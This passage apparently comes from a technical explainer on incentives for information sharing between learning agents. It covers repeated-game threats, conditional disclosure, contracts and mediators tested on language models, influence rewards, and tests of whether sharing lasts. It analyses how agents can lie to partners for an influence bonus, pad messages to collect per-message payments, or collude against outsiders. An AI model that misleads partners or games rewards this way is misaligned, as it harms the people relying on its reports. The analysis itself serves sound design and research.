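If a reading is worth 5 and sending one has a penalty of 2, δ must be at least 0.4. At δ = 0.5, sharing earns 3/0.5 = 6, which is more than 5. At δ = 0.3, it earns only 3/0.7 ≈ 4.3, so the agent should stop sharing. With a penalty of 4, δ must be at least 0.8. If δ is the chance that another round follows, a δ of at least 0.8 means an average of at least five rounds.

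In the model, though, g changes from round to round. An agent that is almost certain of the state learns little from another reading, so the threat of losing it is weak. Ntemos and colleagues therefore use a constrained grim trigger, under which the agents share only while their estimate of the state lies in a certain region. As long as both have shared everything, they have the same information and the same estimate, so each knows when the other will stop. Once the estimate leaves the region, sharing ends for good. A safe choice is a region that the estimate can't leave while both agents share. The condition for δ then uses the smallest g in that region.

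In their simulations, the region in which agents shared grew when the penalty fell and shrank when one agent got a better sensor and so needed its partner less. Both changes make sense, but the exact regions are less trustworthy because the solver was approximate. For example, one run found sharing with sensors that were right 60% of the time, a penalty of 0.027 and δ = 0.9, even though sharing would require a reading worth at least 0.027/0.9 = 0.03 bits and such a sensor provides at most 0.029.

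The threat is also fragile. If two messages are sent each round and 1% of messages get lost, one will go missing after about 50 rounds on average, and grim trigger then ends the sharing permanently. A more forgiving strategy would share again after a while, but it would also punish real withholding less. The agents in this model can't lie, and each can see whether the other has sent its reading. A listener that doesn't know whether the speaker has anything to report can't tell when to punish.

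Training often uses episodes of fixed length, which can undo the threat if the agents can tell how much time is left. Drawing the length at random from a fixed range doesn't fully solve this, since an agent that reaches the upper limit knows it is in the last round. A constant chance of continuing after each round avoids the problem. The agents also need to remember what their partners did earlier to be able to respond to it.

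### Binding the listener first

A speaker may want to share information but fear what the listener will do with it. Forcing such a speaker to disclose would hurt it. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example of two countries on the verge of war over a territory. The first offers a division, and the second can accept or fight. If the second country is strong, it could get a better offer by letting inspectors verify its strength, but the inspectors would also learn which of two places is its weak point.

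Suppose the first country would gain 2 by attacking the weak point and lose 3 by attacking the wrong place. At even odds it expects to lose 0.5, so it doesn't attack. An inspection would show it where the weak point is, and it would then expect to gain 2 by attacking. The strong country may therefore refuse the inspection. If the first country thinks a strong opponent is unlikely enough, it makes a low offer and the two go to war. The unravelling argument fails here because the evidence of strength also reveals the weak point.

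The proposed solution is conditional disclosure, in which each agent submits a program that decides what to reveal and what to do based on the other's program. The second country's program reveals the country's strength only if the other program is bound to make the agreed offer and not to attack. Otherwise, it reveals nothing and punishes the other program. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such programs can support any achievable outcome in which each agent expects to do at least as well as it would under punishment, including outcomes that can't be improved for one agent without hurting another.

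Two programs that each wait for the other's move could wait forever. To avoid this, the programs simulate each other, and with a small probability ε a simulation cooperates without checking further. This leaves them slightly open to exploitation. If ε is 1%, an opponent can gain up to about 2% of the game's highest payoff by cheating.

The practical obstacles are much larger. An agent that shows its program may reveal the information it is withholding, and separately trained neural networks may not be able to read each other's commitments. DiGiovanni and Clifton say current AI systems lack the transparency and the ability to commit that their solution requires.

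A simpler option for a designer who controls the environment is to let a third program act for both agents. In the circular game with a bias of 120 degrees, this program could read both targets and choose the point halfway between them, and both agents would do better than under silence. The program has to make the choice itself, because if it only recommended the halfway point, a listener with access to the bias could add 60 degrees and hit its own target. It also has to read the speaker's true target instead of relying on the speaker's report.

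### Contracts and mediators

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several such arrangements on six language models. The models played four games in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all do better if everyone cooperates. They were told to maximise their own points. Under repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and saw the last three rounds. Under reputation, they changed partners every round and saw their new partner's record. A mediator played for everyone who delegated to it and chose its action based on who had delegated. A contract set payments between players for particular actions. The models proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts.

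In the table below, 0% is what players earn if all are selfish, and 100% is what they earn if all cooperate. The last column comes from a simulated population in which better-scoring models became more common.

| Arrangement | Average over all pairings | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including partners' partners | 23% | not tested |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | not tested |
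| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Contracts and mediators did best in the mixed population, although the margins of error are wide and GPT-4o, the oldest of the six models, reached only 45% with contracts. The last column suggests that pressure to score well doesn't have to destroy cooperation when the arrangement rewards it. In theory, however, universal selfishness is still a stable outcome under every arrangement, so none guarantees cooperation.

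These games involved actions rather than the sharing of private information, which is harder to write into a contract. Tewolde and colleagues give an example in which the two players resemble a speaker and a listener. The first player earns 0 by helping and 1 by not helping, and the second can turn the help into 10. If the second commits to paying 5 for help, each ends up with 5. But the contract works only if both can see whether the first player helped. A listener may be unable to tell whether a report is true or complete, or whether there was anything to report. Tewolde and colleagues also warn that cooperation can become collusion, since agents that share information may use it against people outside the agreement.

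A contract that pays for each message also rewards sending more messages, even if they carry no information. In the two-state game, a speaker that always sent X would collect the full payment and tell the listener nothing. A speaker could also split one useful report into ten messages to collect more. The payment to the first pair of warehouse robots avoided this problem because opening the mask itself discloses information.

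The robots in Mitri and colleagues' 2011 study provide indirect evidence that message counts are a poor basis for rewards, although the robots weren't rewarded for signalling. How often they lit up did not vary significantly with how closely related they were. Among clones, groups that lit up more often scored higher (a correlation of 0.88), but among unrelated robots they scored lower (−0.49). When the researchers penalised each moment of light, the signals' reliability still depended on relatedness in much the same way, so penalising messages may discourage padding but doesn't remove a motive to mislead.

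A safer reward depends on how much the message improves the listener's choice, as in the information rewards for language models. To calculate it, the designer has to know which choice was right. The reward also depends on how well the listener uses the information, so a speaker may get no reward for a good report if the listener uses it poorly.

### Rewarding influence

A pair that has never found a code needs a different remedy. One candidate is the influence reward of Jaques and colleagues, which pays the speaker for having an effect on its partner. The reward at each step becomes

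α · e + β · c,

where e is the ordinary reward, α and β are weights, and c is the causal influence of the message sent, which is the inner sum of the CIC formula.

In the junction example, message X has slightly more influence than Y, so the bonus at first favours X whether or not X is true. But as the speaker sends X more often, the listener's average behaviour approaches its behaviour after X, and the influence of X falls. The bonus therefore encourages the speaker to use both messages. On average, it rewards the mutual information between what the speaker sends and what the listener does.

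Jaques and colleagues tested the influence reward in two social dilemmas. In one, agents collected apples that grew back more slowly if they picked too many. In the other, somebody had to clean a river before apples would grow. Agents with the influence reward earned more as a group than agents without it, whether the reward applied to their ordinary actions or to their messages. These results are encouraging because a message channel alone hadn't helped self-interested agents in these games. But calculating the influence reward directly requires access to the listener's policy during training, and the basic version also keeps the agents that earn it separate from those they influence.

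The influence bonus gives the speaker nothing to learn from while the listener ignores every message, which may be why a similar reward failed in the digit and Treasure Hunt tasks. Influence rewards make more sense once the listener starts to respond.

They can also reward manipulation. As *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out, the bonus doesn't depend on whether the influence benefits anybody. Take the speaker with opposed interests and a listener that follows messages 90% of the time. If the speaker uses both messages equally often, its influence is 0.53 bits whether it tells the truth or lies. With α and β both set to 1, its reward changes as follows:

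| Speaker's behaviour | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Always sends the same message | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Tells the truth | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| Lies | 0.90 | 1.43 |

The bonus makes telling the truth better for the agent than staying silent, but lying is still better than both. A listener that keeps learning will eventually stop trusting the lies, which limits the damage, but a frozen or slow-learning listener lacks this protection.

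An agent can steer its partner even with true statements. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026) describes a cautious player that chooses the branch of a game with the best guaranteed payoff. The other player truthfully commits to what it will do on one branch, which leads the cautious player to choose that branch and raises the other player's payoff from 2 to 3.

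An influence bonus is less likely to encourage misleading messages when agents have a common payoff, since misleading a partner then lowers the speaker's own reward. *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds an influence bonus to a team reward. The weight on the bonus has to be small enough that agents don't sacrifice the team's result for more influence. An influence bonus is the wrong remedy for a speaker that conceals information because sharing hurts it.

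### Checking that sharing lasts

A designer can remove a bonus that helps agents find a code once they have found it, since a speaker that gains by sharing should keep sharing without the bonus. If the bonus instead makes up for what a speaker loses by sharing, the loss returns when the bonus stops. The speaker in the first pair of warehouse robots would probably then go back to hiding information, so the designer should plan to keep the bonus.

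To find out whether sharing lasts without an incentive, the designer has to remove the incentive and keep training the agents. Cambier and colleagues note that evolved signalling rules in robot swarms change only during training, so they stay the same after deployment. A speaker whose training has stopped will therefore keep sharing even if sharing now lowers its reward. Freezing the speaker can be an easy way to preserve sharing, as long as the task and the partners don't change.

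The agents also need to keep exploring. A speaker that shares 99.9% of the time rarely tries silence, so it gets little evidence of what silence would earn. If a simple policy chooses between sharing and silence and follows the exact slope of its reward, its sharing rate takes about 76 times as long to fall to 50% from 99.9% as from 90%. In a short test, this delay could easily look like lasting cooperation.

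In *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system*, Song, Shen and colleagues (2026) simulated networks of 2,500 players who could signal an intention to cooperate before deciding whether to help their neighbours. Without exploration, most runs ended with nearly everyone cooperating or nearly everyone defecting. Cooperation was highest on average when players tried a random strategy in about one update in 1,000. That rate may not suit other learners, but the result shows that the amount of exploration can determine whether players end up cooperating.

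To test whether sharing lasts without the incentive, the designer can run three saved copies of the trained pair: one with the incentive, one without it, and one without it where the speaker is also penalised for sharing. If even the penalised speaker keeps sharing, the test is too short or the agents explore too little. If that speaker falls silent after 100,000 rounds, the copy without the incentive should run for several times as long, since a smaller loss takes longer to change behaviour. In each copy, the designer should measure how much the messages improve the listener's choice, because a speaker can keep sending just as many messages after they stop carrying information.

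Arrangements that rely on a threat or a contract need their own tests. For repeated play, the designer can drop a single message and see whether sharing recovers, then introduce a new partner or announce the last round. For a contract, the designer can stop enforcing the payments. If sharing then collapses, the designer has to keep the enforcement or change the task so that sharing benefits the agent without it, as the new ending rule did in the negotiation game.
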